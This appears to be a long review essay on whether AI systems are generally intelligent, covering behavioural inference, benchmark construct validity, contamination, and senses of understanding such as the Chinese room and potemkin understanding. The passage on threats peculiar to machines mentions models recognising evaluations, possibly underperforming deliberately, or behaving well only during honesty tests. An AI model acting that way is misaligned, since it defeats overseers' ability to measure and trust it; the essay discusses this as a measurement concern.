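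Chen and colleagues don't always distinguish the behaviour from the ability, though. Ali Hasan, in the same thread, quotes a passage in which they say that a system has a world model if it can answer what-if questions correctly, which treats the behaviour as all there is to the ability. Hasan objects that they never address John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that right answers don't guarantee understanding.

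### People as the paradigm

Daniel Story objects to the shift from talking about human tasks to alleging anthropocentrism. Chen and colleagues argue that a body is unnecessary because we would credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence. Will Conner suspects that this confuses intelligence with general intelligence, since the alien could have the first without the second.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that the study of machine abilities has to begin with human ones, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language. In their view, researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for without treating them as necessary conditions. If a definition of thinking included the physical material that carries it out in humans, for example, silicon machines would fail by definition, whatever experiments showed.

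This keeps the premise that people are the paradigm, but Chen and colleagues could then no longer strictly define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. They would need another account of which human abilities matter, and a critic could reasonably ask for it before accepting that the missing abilities are inessential.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

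Tim Maudlin argues that we don't judge other people by behaviour alone, because we also know that they are people. He points out that a quick look is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store was grown, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making convincing fakes and some might be on the shelf. He considers it ordinary good reasoning, not bias, to take account of how language models were made.

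Konigsberg makes the same point about pain. When people say that they are in pain, we also know that they have nerves, bodies that can be injured, and a childhood in which they learned the word. This knowledge supports the inference that they are in pain, and we have none of it for a machine. Similar background knowledge supports Turing's polite convention that everyone thinks.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, makes clear where such background knowledge enters:

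odds of competence after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the result with competence ÷ probability of the result without it)

Suppose someone passes an algebra exam. If she had no phone, the pass is strong evidence that she knows algebra, because she would almost certainly have failed otherwise. If she had a phone, a possibility Maudlin mentions, the pass tells us very little, because she was about as likely to pass without knowing algebra as with it. Much the same is true of a language model that passes after seeing the exam questions during training.

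Maudlin is therefore right that origins matter, and the premise is false if it means that we use only behaviour. But the formula also implies that better tests can make up for missing background knowledge. If a task is new enough that stored answers wouldn't help, success is improbable without competence. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could convince him by itself, he said no, because the lookup table produces good output with no intelligence. That example rules out certainty from output alone, but behaviour can still make competence very probable when combined with what we know about memory and training.

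### The same standard for machines

In his *Nature* letter, Vannacci objects to treating human minds and language models as two black boxes. We form the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose workings we don't fully understand, and we have no other explanation for their cognitive behaviour. But we built language models, and he holds that their known mechanism, the statistical optimization of token prediction, already explains what they do. He writes that establishing machine intelligence would require evidence that this mechanism alone can't fully account for the behaviour.

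This condition is too strict. Every computer's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so no computer could satisfy it, even though Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. And a complete account of a mathematician's neurons wouldn't show that she wasn't thinking. Vannacci could answer that humans are a special case because the word "intelligence" got its meaning from them. Block similarly says that if people turned out to work like his lookup machine, we would still be intelligent, provided the word refers to whatever goes on in us. But this only explains why discoveries about the brain couldn't show that people are unintelligent. It gives no reason to think that having a mechanism makes a machine unintelligent.

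How much the known mechanism explains also matters, because the training objective doesn't reveal which procedures the network learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". In 1950, Turing already wanted the game to be open to machines whose workings their builders couldn't satisfactorily describe because they had used largely experimental methods.

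Millière and Rathkopf give the best case for a common standard. They define anthropocentric bias roughly as judging language models by human standards without good reason, and refusing to recognize real competence that differs from ours. They note that researchers readily ask whether a model succeeded without having the competence being tested, but seldom ask whether it failed despite having it. Researchers in human psychology ask both questions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related bias, the habit of judging other beings against an inflated picture of human ability, which Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". For instance, someone might demand near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips.

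They also criticize what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's method isn't general if it differs substantially from the human one. If a network learned a procedure for addition that works for any numbers, they would call it competent even if people don't use that procedure. They would not call a network competent if it relied on a table of memorized sums, because it couldn't handle a sum that wasn't in the table.

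So Millière and Rathkopf agree with Block and Maudlin that the process matters, but they differ from Maudlin over which feature of it counts. Maudlin asks whether the system does something "appropriately similar" to what we do, while Millière and Rathkopf ask whether its method is general and flexible. Block's Martians are a problem for Maudlin if "similar" means much more than general and flexible. Maudlin says he would more readily credit a silicon alien, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But evolution is a reason to expect a general method, and if we could establish directly that a machine has one, it's hard to see why its lack of an evolutionary history would still matter.

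Judging machines and people by the same standard can also count against machines. One commenter at Leiter Reports pointed out that language models have data, memory and energy that no person has. The commenter said that claiming human-level intelligence for them is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing "we achieved flight". The analogy is exaggerated, because a cannonball can't choose where to land. But it is fair to expect more from a system that has read far more than any person could, especially on questions where wide reading helps.

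### Whether current systems meet the standard

The Turing-test level is the weaker part of the evidence. Johnson reports that judges identified GPT-4.5 as human much more often than they did the actual humans. The judges evidently relied on cues that are poor signs of being human, and there is little reason to think those cues are better signs of intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, which reportedly passed by relying on conversational tricks and inexpert judges. The expert level is stronger evidence because a proof has to be correct, not merely convincing. How well an exam score measures a broader ability is a question of construct validity.

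Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models. That's true, but Maudlin's point explains why a short conversation with a stranger is enough. We already know a lot about what people who talk like that can usually do. We have no comparable knowledge about machines, so we have to check more of their abilities separately.

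Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could sort pictures they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorized the photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. They had a real but narrow competence, and it would have been a mistake to infer a broader one.

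Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main evidence is the news-source study, in which models and people worked under identical conditions. The two groups often agreed, but the models were more confident than the people when the evidence was weak. People explained their doubts by citing missing corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to sound sure even when the material included explicit warnings of uncertainty. The researchers call this replacement of evaluation with plausible-sounding text "epistemia".

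Lampinen's experiment with nested sentences showed that identical conditions aren't always fair, and a few examples of withheld judgment might have changed the models' answers here. But the material already included the warnings, so unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The study appeared in 2025, and newer models may do better. It did establish that agreement on the final verdict can hide a difference in judgment. The researchers found that difference by looking at more behaviour (confidence, reasons and abstentions), so the study is as much a reason to improve behavioural tests as a reason not to rely on behaviour.

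Konigsberg thinks better tests won't be enough and that AI evaluation needs the same change psychology went through. From John Watson's manifesto of 1913 until the late 1950s, academic psychologists largely followed behaviourism and accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. They then started to ask about internal processes again, in the cognitive revolution. Two AI systems can give identical answers, one by working them out and the other by retrieving them, and researchers who record only the answers can't tell which is which.

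Konigsberg is right about answers alone, and he doesn't want to abandon behavioural evidence. But cognitive psychologists kept using behaviour to study the mind, by measuring errors and reaction times and designing tasks on which rival processes would give different results. Konigsberg's claim that AI researchers currently have no way to ask about process also goes too far. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the procedures inside a network and alter parts of it to see what changes. Millière and Rathkopf recommend this as the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. They caution that researchers can find a pattern inside a network that looks meaningful but contributes little to what the network does.

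### Which rival explanations remain

Pure lookup is no longer a serious explanation. No physical memory could hold Block's list, and the models have proved theorems that had long been open, so nobody had stored the answers. Block also suggested a smaller hybrid, which would combine a limited set of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks and converse about as well as most people do. Something like that might have explained much casual chat, but it can't explain how a model works out the aim of an unfamiliar game and then finishes it in fewer moves than most people need. Memorization can still explain particular scores when the test questions were in the training data.

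Recombination of training text is harder to assess because people mean different things by it. Some mean that models stitch together phrases, or that they interpolate, filling in gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter at Leiter Reports predicted on this basis that language models would not produce original proofs, and that prediction has failed. Another pointed out that interpolation is hard even to define for such systems, since almost any new input differs from the training examples in some of its many dimensions. He also cited studies of the circuits inside models. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. It works on sequences that never appeared in training, so it is a procedure rather than a stored phrase. Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained on clock-style addition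 had formed a general method while memorized answers were still interfering with its results.

Others mean that the models recombine known techniques. Quattrociocchi and colleagues took this view of the proofs that models had found by early 2026 for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The evidence for it was fairly good at the time. A paper quoted at Leiter Reports said that several supposedly new solutions were already in the literature, and that the right expert could easily have found the others. The later proofs make it much less plausible that models succeed only on problems that experts had neglected. The models may still combine known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too, so it counts against the models' intelligence only if people also do something that the models can't.

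Two rival explanations are more plausible. One is that models have many real competences, but narrower ones than the same performance would indicate in a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models are still limited in robustness, abstraction and transfer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with systematic generalization and multistep reasoning, but only in bounded domains. If this explanation is right, small changes to a task should make models fail where a person who did equally well on the original task would not.

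The other explanation is that models do well where a clear standard of correctness shaped their training, and elsewhere fall back on what sounds plausible. That would fit both the confident verdicts on news sources and METR's experience with models that do excellent technical work but design evaluations its staff can't use. Judgment could also be an ordinary skill that developers haven't yet found a good way to train. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need tasks where the plausible answer is wrong and the model has enough evidence to see that it is.

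## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

Much of the evidence about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, many of which are named after an ability, such as reasoning or common sense. The designers choose the name, so it isn't evidence that the benchmark measures that ability. Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability. Reasoning ability is a construct, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and so infer from tests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusions people draw from it about a construct.

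### Validity in psychological testing

A committee of American psychologists coined the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s while working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists can check a test meant only to predict college grades by comparing its scores with the grades, but they have no such standard for anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl therefore proposed a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. For example, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety should correlate with how tense a student's friends think he is and how much his palms sweat when he is told he failed an exam. The correlation with sweaty palms alone could mean that the test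 measures academic ambition, so psychologists also need results that would rule ambition out.

The network can improve on the evidence it started from. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch. So researchers can start testing without a perfect definition, as the example of gold suggested, but they need to agree on roughly the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't. Competing definitions of AGI likewise lead researchers to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

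Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. An algebra exam may be a good measure of who knows algebra but a poor way to predict who would make a good engineer. Messick described two main threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where the scores partly reflect something else. This can make a test too hard, as when a history exam requires fluent English, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

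Researchers look for several kinds of evidence, all of which Messick treats as parts of construct validity:

- Content validity: the tasks cover the important parts of the construct. WinoGrande, a benchmark of common sense, only asks what a pronoun refers to, so it leaves out most of common sense, such as judging social situations.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from different tests of the same construct. GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks and was also the only one of five models to solve any of a separate set of open problems.
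- Discriminant validity: the scores don't agree too closely with those from tests of other constructs. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so the two sets of benchmarks don't measure exactly the same thing.
- Criterion validity: the scores match an outcome outside the test. A programming benchmark has it if the maintainers of real software accept more changes from the models that score higher.

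Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests aren't enough. This matters for language models because models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so a trivia quiz could correlate well with a reasoning test across models even if the quiz required no reasoning. By this definition, if Gopnik is right that general intelligence doesn't exist, no benchmark can be a valid measure of it, however well the scores predict other things.

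One objection is that nobody can directly observe whether the attribute exists, and that thermometers were useful long before physicists knew what temperature was. Borsboom and colleagues could reply that those thermometers were already valid because temperature was moving the mercury. They define what validity is, while Cronbach and Meehl's network is a way to find out whether a test has it. The practical difference is that Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score. Messick also thought that evidence about process might be the most illuminating kind. Ananya describes how Nouha Dziri's team checked each step of multiplications by GPT-4 and two older models. Some correct answers came with completely wrong steps, so the answers alone gave too favourable a picture.

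### How benchmark designers justify their tests

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well LLM benchmark designers deal with construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522 as irrelevant. A team of 29 experts then kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its designers drew.

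| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% (of these definitions, 47.8% were contested) |
| Took at least some tasks from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Chose tasks only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
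| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness, but the list of possible weaknesses is long, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about the 46 papers that two of them coded (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The lack of statistics is harder to excuse, because without an estimate of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a model's two-point lead is luck.

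Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse their errors, and argue for the benchmark's construct validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. But the problems require reading and calculation as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could reflect a failure in any of the three. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen the originals in training. The designers also called GSM8K useful for probing "informal reasoning", which is a much broader ability than school arithmetic.

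### From a FrontierMath score to general intelligence

FrontierMath is a much harder benchmark, with 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Someone might draw three conclusions from that score, each from the one before:

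1. The models can solve problems like these.
2. They can do mathematical research.
3. They are generally intelligent.

All three depend on a correct answer key. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026 by correcting 135 and removing 12. A score of 94% before the correction would have been suspicious, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong answer unless it has seen that answer.

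The first conclusion assumes that the models worked the answers out and that the problems are typical of their kind. There is good evidence that they did work them out. Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 private problems in the hardest tier that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, unless the unseen problems happened to be much easier. But "problems like these" is a narrow category. Each has a definite answer that a short computer program can return, and the scoring checks only that answer, not the argument for it.

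The second conclusion assumes that solving set problems can stand in for research, which risks what Messick called underrepresentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested a pre-release version of Astra and four other models on 68 open conjectures. Bloom had chosen these for their interest and difficulty from the problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each model had one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%, and the other models settled none.

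Astra was nearly perfect on research-level problems with known answers and usually failed on open ones. Part of the difference came from the need to use Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an AI proof of another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The 3% figure also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of October 29, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Mathematicians have also started to credit AI in their papers. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

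Current systems can therefore do an important part of mathematical research, but the proofs are much better evidence of this than the FrontierMath score. Neither shows whether a system can find good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that it is often much harder to discover what the crucial lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) should state than to prove them.

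The third conclusion assumes that a system with this mathematical ability is also able in most other areas. That would be a reasonable guess about a person, since people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis can test whether models' abilities are related in the same way. Astra is only slightly behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so comparing them gives no reason to think that mathematical and software engineering ability are unrelated. But the models designed evaluations poorly at METR, which is a reason not to infer good judgment from technical skill. Supporting the third conclusion requires testing the other abilities directly, and the mathematics score is then a small part of the evidence.

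### Threats peculiar to machines

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It resembles Messick's case of pupils who already know the reading passage, but a language model may have been trained on most of the public internet. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained parts of two well-known benchmarks. Contamination comes in degrees. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a spectrum from copying a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that can count as legitimate research. One defence is to use recent material. OpenAI built a new test of Astra's ability to exploit software flaws from flaws of the previous three months, because the model might have learned about older ones in training.

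Developers can also train towards a test without using any of its items, by having the model practise similar tasks or by keeping whichever training methods raise the score. Bean and colleagues count this as contamination in effect. Whether it makes the test invalid depends on what else improves. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching, where the test still measures intellectual ability if pupils' schoolwork improves along with their scores, but is a poor measure if only the scores go up. For models, researchers can check whether the gains carry over to tasks that nobody trained them for.

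A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them or show further progress. Astra's 98% on Tier 4 is an example. The ability being tested may extend much further than a saturated benchmark can measure. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that designers of reasoning benchmarks now have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who can beat the models.

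Scores also depend on tools and prompts. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and Ananya reports that reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions can change a model's score. A model can also get the same score twice by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in the ordinary web app and six in Epoch's own harness, for a total of eight distinct problems. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit the odd consequence that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

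Some models can tell when they are taking a test. In the safety report it issued with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). People react to tests too. Cronbach and Meehl mention personality tests on which scores change when people are told to "make yourself look good to an employer". How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help anyone solve the problems, though a model could deliberately do badly. A test of honesty is more vulnerable, because a model that recognises it may behave well only during the test.

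### Measurement invariance

A test can avoid all these problems, have a long record of success with people, and still mean something different for a model. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same construct in the same way in different groups. For people and models it requires that

P(score | ability, person) = P(score | ability, model)

For a benchmark score to mean the same thing for people and models, a person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each score. Messick regarded it as an empirical question whether a score means the same thing in different groups.

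The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of common sense, failed this condition. One item describes a tree that crashes through a roof in a storm and ends "Now, I have to get it repaired." People work out that "it" is the roof because they know about storms and houses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered such items until they made no sense and common sense could not help. RoBERTa, an early language model, still chose the official answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. It was evidently using associations between words, such as "roof" and "repaired". A model could therefore score higher than a person with the same amount of common sense. Invariance can also fail when a model has the ability but scores lower because it has trouble with the format.

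Tests for people work partly because people have limited memories. A student who passes a medical exam can usually apply what she has learned, since she couldn't have memorised an answer to every possible question. Models have different limits, and in the "potemkin" experiments they defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them. Psychologists look for failures of invariance by matching people from two groups on ability and comparing their answers item by item. To do this with people and models, researchers would first need a measure of ability that works for both, which they lack. They can still change items in ways that shouldn't affect the answers. In 2024, Erik Arakelyan's team reworded sentences without altering their meaning, and the models reversed as many as 58% of their judgments. The same method can be used on newer models, which may be more consistent.

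When invariance fails, meaning that a test doesn't measure the same ability in models as in humans, a model that outscores 90% of lawyers on the bar exam isn't necessarily a better lawyer than they are.

### The case for private, novel and real-world tasks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that better tasks already address many of these worries. If designers keep their problems private, models are much less likely to have seen them. Open problems are safer still, because nobody has a complete solution that could leak. Adamczewski and Bloom add that success on an open problem directly measures whether AI can advance a field, which is what people ultimately want to know.

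Testing a system on real-world tasks can make it unnecessary to measure a construct. A company that wants to know whether an agent can fix its bugs can give the agent some bugs to fix, without measuring its reasoning ability. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about work samples, tests in which people do part of the job. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes evaluating tasks, which suits specialised systems, from evaluating abilities, which is necessary for general systems because they have to solve problems they have never faced. Most worries about constructs concern the evaluation of abilities.

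The defenders are largely right about tasks, but their reply is less complete for general intelligence, because a claim of general intelligence also covers kinds of task that nobody has tried yet. Tasks also stop being new once someone solves them. Epoch AI says it can drop any Erdős problem that was solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest, but that set will shrink. Real work also brings irrelevant difficulties, as the Lean requirement did. Still, the more unrelated new tasks a system succeeds at, the less plausible narrow explanations of its success become. Cronbach and Meehl expected evidence for a construct to build up in this way.

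Defenders can also accuse the critics of a double standard. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists carry out Cronbach and Meehl's programme, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Critics are then demanding more validation for AI benchmarks than psychologists usually provide for their own tests. But the background knowledge about people that Maudlin pointed to partly justifies this difference. Experience with language models is much shorter, and developers replace the models every few months.

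## Understanding

Understanding is one of the constructs people most readily infer from test scores. Until a few years ago, AI researchers mostly agreed that their systems didn't understand data the way people do, as Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) recount in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. Large language models ended that agreement, partly because "understanding" has several meanings and the models do better by some than by others.

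### Four senses of the word

Baking can illustrate the main senses of "understanding". Anyone who knows English understands the sentence "the dough won't rise without yeast". Someone who knows that yeast gives off gas, and that stretchy dough traps it, also understands why the sentence is true. A baker applies the idea to new cases, for instance by leaving the dough longer in a cold kitchen. A beginner may suddenly feel that it all makes sense.

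In people, practical skill, knowledge of how something works and the feeling of understanding it usually go together, but a person can have one without the others. A baker may bake well in any kitchen without having heard of carbon dioxide, and a student may feel sure of a topic and fail the exam. Some philosophers nevertheless think conscious experience contributes to understanding. A person can know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth and grasp it much better on seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. If the comparison helps her work things out, tests can detect the improvement. If it changes only how the fact feels to her, it is more relevant to consciousness than to general intelligence. The most important kind of understanding for general intelligence is a grasp of how the parts of something fit together, which people usually test with explanations, new cases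 and what-if questions.

### The Princeton framework

The bowling-ball example comes from *Machine understanding* (Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), which treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. "Does AI understand?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies both. The system might be language models in general, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model and its user together. The target might be English grammar, contract law or a particular patient.

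The next step is to say what understanding consists in. On a model-based account, it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the target works. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. Huili Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes

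d = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It ignores air resistance and gets only 76% right. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP. A model-based account favours EQUATION, because the formula captures how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can favour it too, if the test includes times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table.

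Either account can add a requirement about the system's experience or about its history, such as whether it learned from the target directly or through other people. The last two steps are to check that the evidence suits the chosen account and to make a claim no broader than the evidence supports. "Does this chatbot understand anxiety?" then becomes several questions. Can it predict how a change in a patient's routine would affect her panic attacks? Do its answers depend on an internal representation of what triggers them? Did it learn from clinical records or from novels? Researchers can investigate all of these, but they have no accepted way to find out whether the chatbot has ever felt anxious.

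The framework is neutral about which account is correct, and its designers think the best choice depends on the purpose. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) suggests one purpose, deciding when to trust a system. Its example is a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. She can't tell from a 95% benchmark score whether to trust this diagnosis, and she can't look up the model's record on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has. She needs to know whether the model grasps how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together. Doctors trust some drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, so a good record can be enough for ordinary cases, but it helps much less with an unusual one.

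### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. A rule book in English tells him which characters to pass back, and he identifies them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The argument runs roughly as follows:

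1. A computer program works only by manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding Chinese requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form isn't enough to provide that grasp.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

The room is meant to establish the third premise. Searle does everything a computer would do to run the program, and he doesn't understand a word. The rule book could contain any program, so the example doesn't depend on a crude one, as Block's lookup machine does.

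According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and the whole system understands Chinese. We wouldn't expect a single brain cell to understand English either. Searle answered that he could memorize the rule book and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that if anything inside him understood Chinese, he would too. Suppose the Chinese answers describe a childhood in Shanghai and a love of opera. Asked in English, Searle would sincerely deny having either. The answers would express memories and tastes that aren't his, so the fact that he doesn't understand Chinese doesn't rule out that something in him does, although the systems reply doesn't prove it.

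The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the things Chinese words refer to. If the program controlled a robot that could see and handle hamburgers, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to real ones. Searle said that people who make this reply concede his point that symbol manipulation alone isn't enough, which seems fair. He added that the robot wouldn't understand either, because a man inside it would receive the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols. Here he again assumes that the whole system can't understand if the man doesn't.

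A version of the robot reply concerns whether language models can refer to things in the world. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can refer to him because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who met him. Huili Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers think language models can refer to him in the same way, through the people who wrote their training text. Critics say referring to him requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate.

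If Searle's Chinese room argument works, it applies equally to every program, so it can't help anyone tell a program that grasps medicine from one that repeats medical phrases. Searle also grants that the room's answers are perfect, so a system could do every kind of intellectual work and still not understand by his standard. His argument is about whether symbols mean anything to the system, and it doesn't address how much the system can explain, predict and apply.

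### World models and what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On a functional view, which the *Nature* article shares, having a world model is just having that ability. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a domain more generally, as answering the questions about it satisfactorily. Examiners cannot ask every question, so they have to take a sample. A good explanation helps them because it implicitly answers many similar questions.

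Other researchers use "world model" to mean an internal representation that preserves the structure of part of the world and affects what the system does. They object that a system can give correct answers without a unified model. For example, a network trained on taxi routes predicted routes well even though the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

A defender of the functional view can reply that the examiners should have asked more questions. Asking for a way around a closed road is a what-if question, and a map with imaginary streets will eventually give a bad answer. A network of limited size could cope with every combination of closed roads only if it contained something that functioned as a map. This is a good reply about the full set of questions, but examiners only ever ask some of them, and a patchwork of shortcuts may be enough for those. Researchers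 have tried to get around this problem by testing whether models can use what they appear to have learned in unfamiliar ways, and by examining the models' internal workings.

### Concepts that models define but misapply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognize one, so a teacher doesn't need to check hundreds of poems. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, a correct definition may be little evidence that they understand the concept. The paper calls this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

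"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, but the models often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They failed 40% of the time when writing an example and 40% when editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

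Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and then judge them in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another test, models that had answered a question correctly wrote new questions on the same topic, answered them, and graded the answers. By the models' own standards, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. o3-mini did no better than average on this test, despite its consistency in judging its own examples.

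The main weakness is that no group of people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. That's convincing for the rhyme, but less so for some of the other tasks. One task was to write a story that showed two psychological biases while avoiding a third, and many people who can define all three would find that hard. Models also process text as tokens, which makes syllables and rhymes harder for them than for people, but this can't explain the failures in game theory. A grading mistake may also be a slip, which people who understand a subject make too.

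The experiments still show that a correct definition was much weaker evidence of understanding in these models than it usually is in a person. When a model also judged some examples correctly, it was only modestly more likely to succeed later. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to the systems of December 2026. Correct definitions may well remain weak evidence, though, because newer models were trained on the same textbooks.

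### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same advance. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

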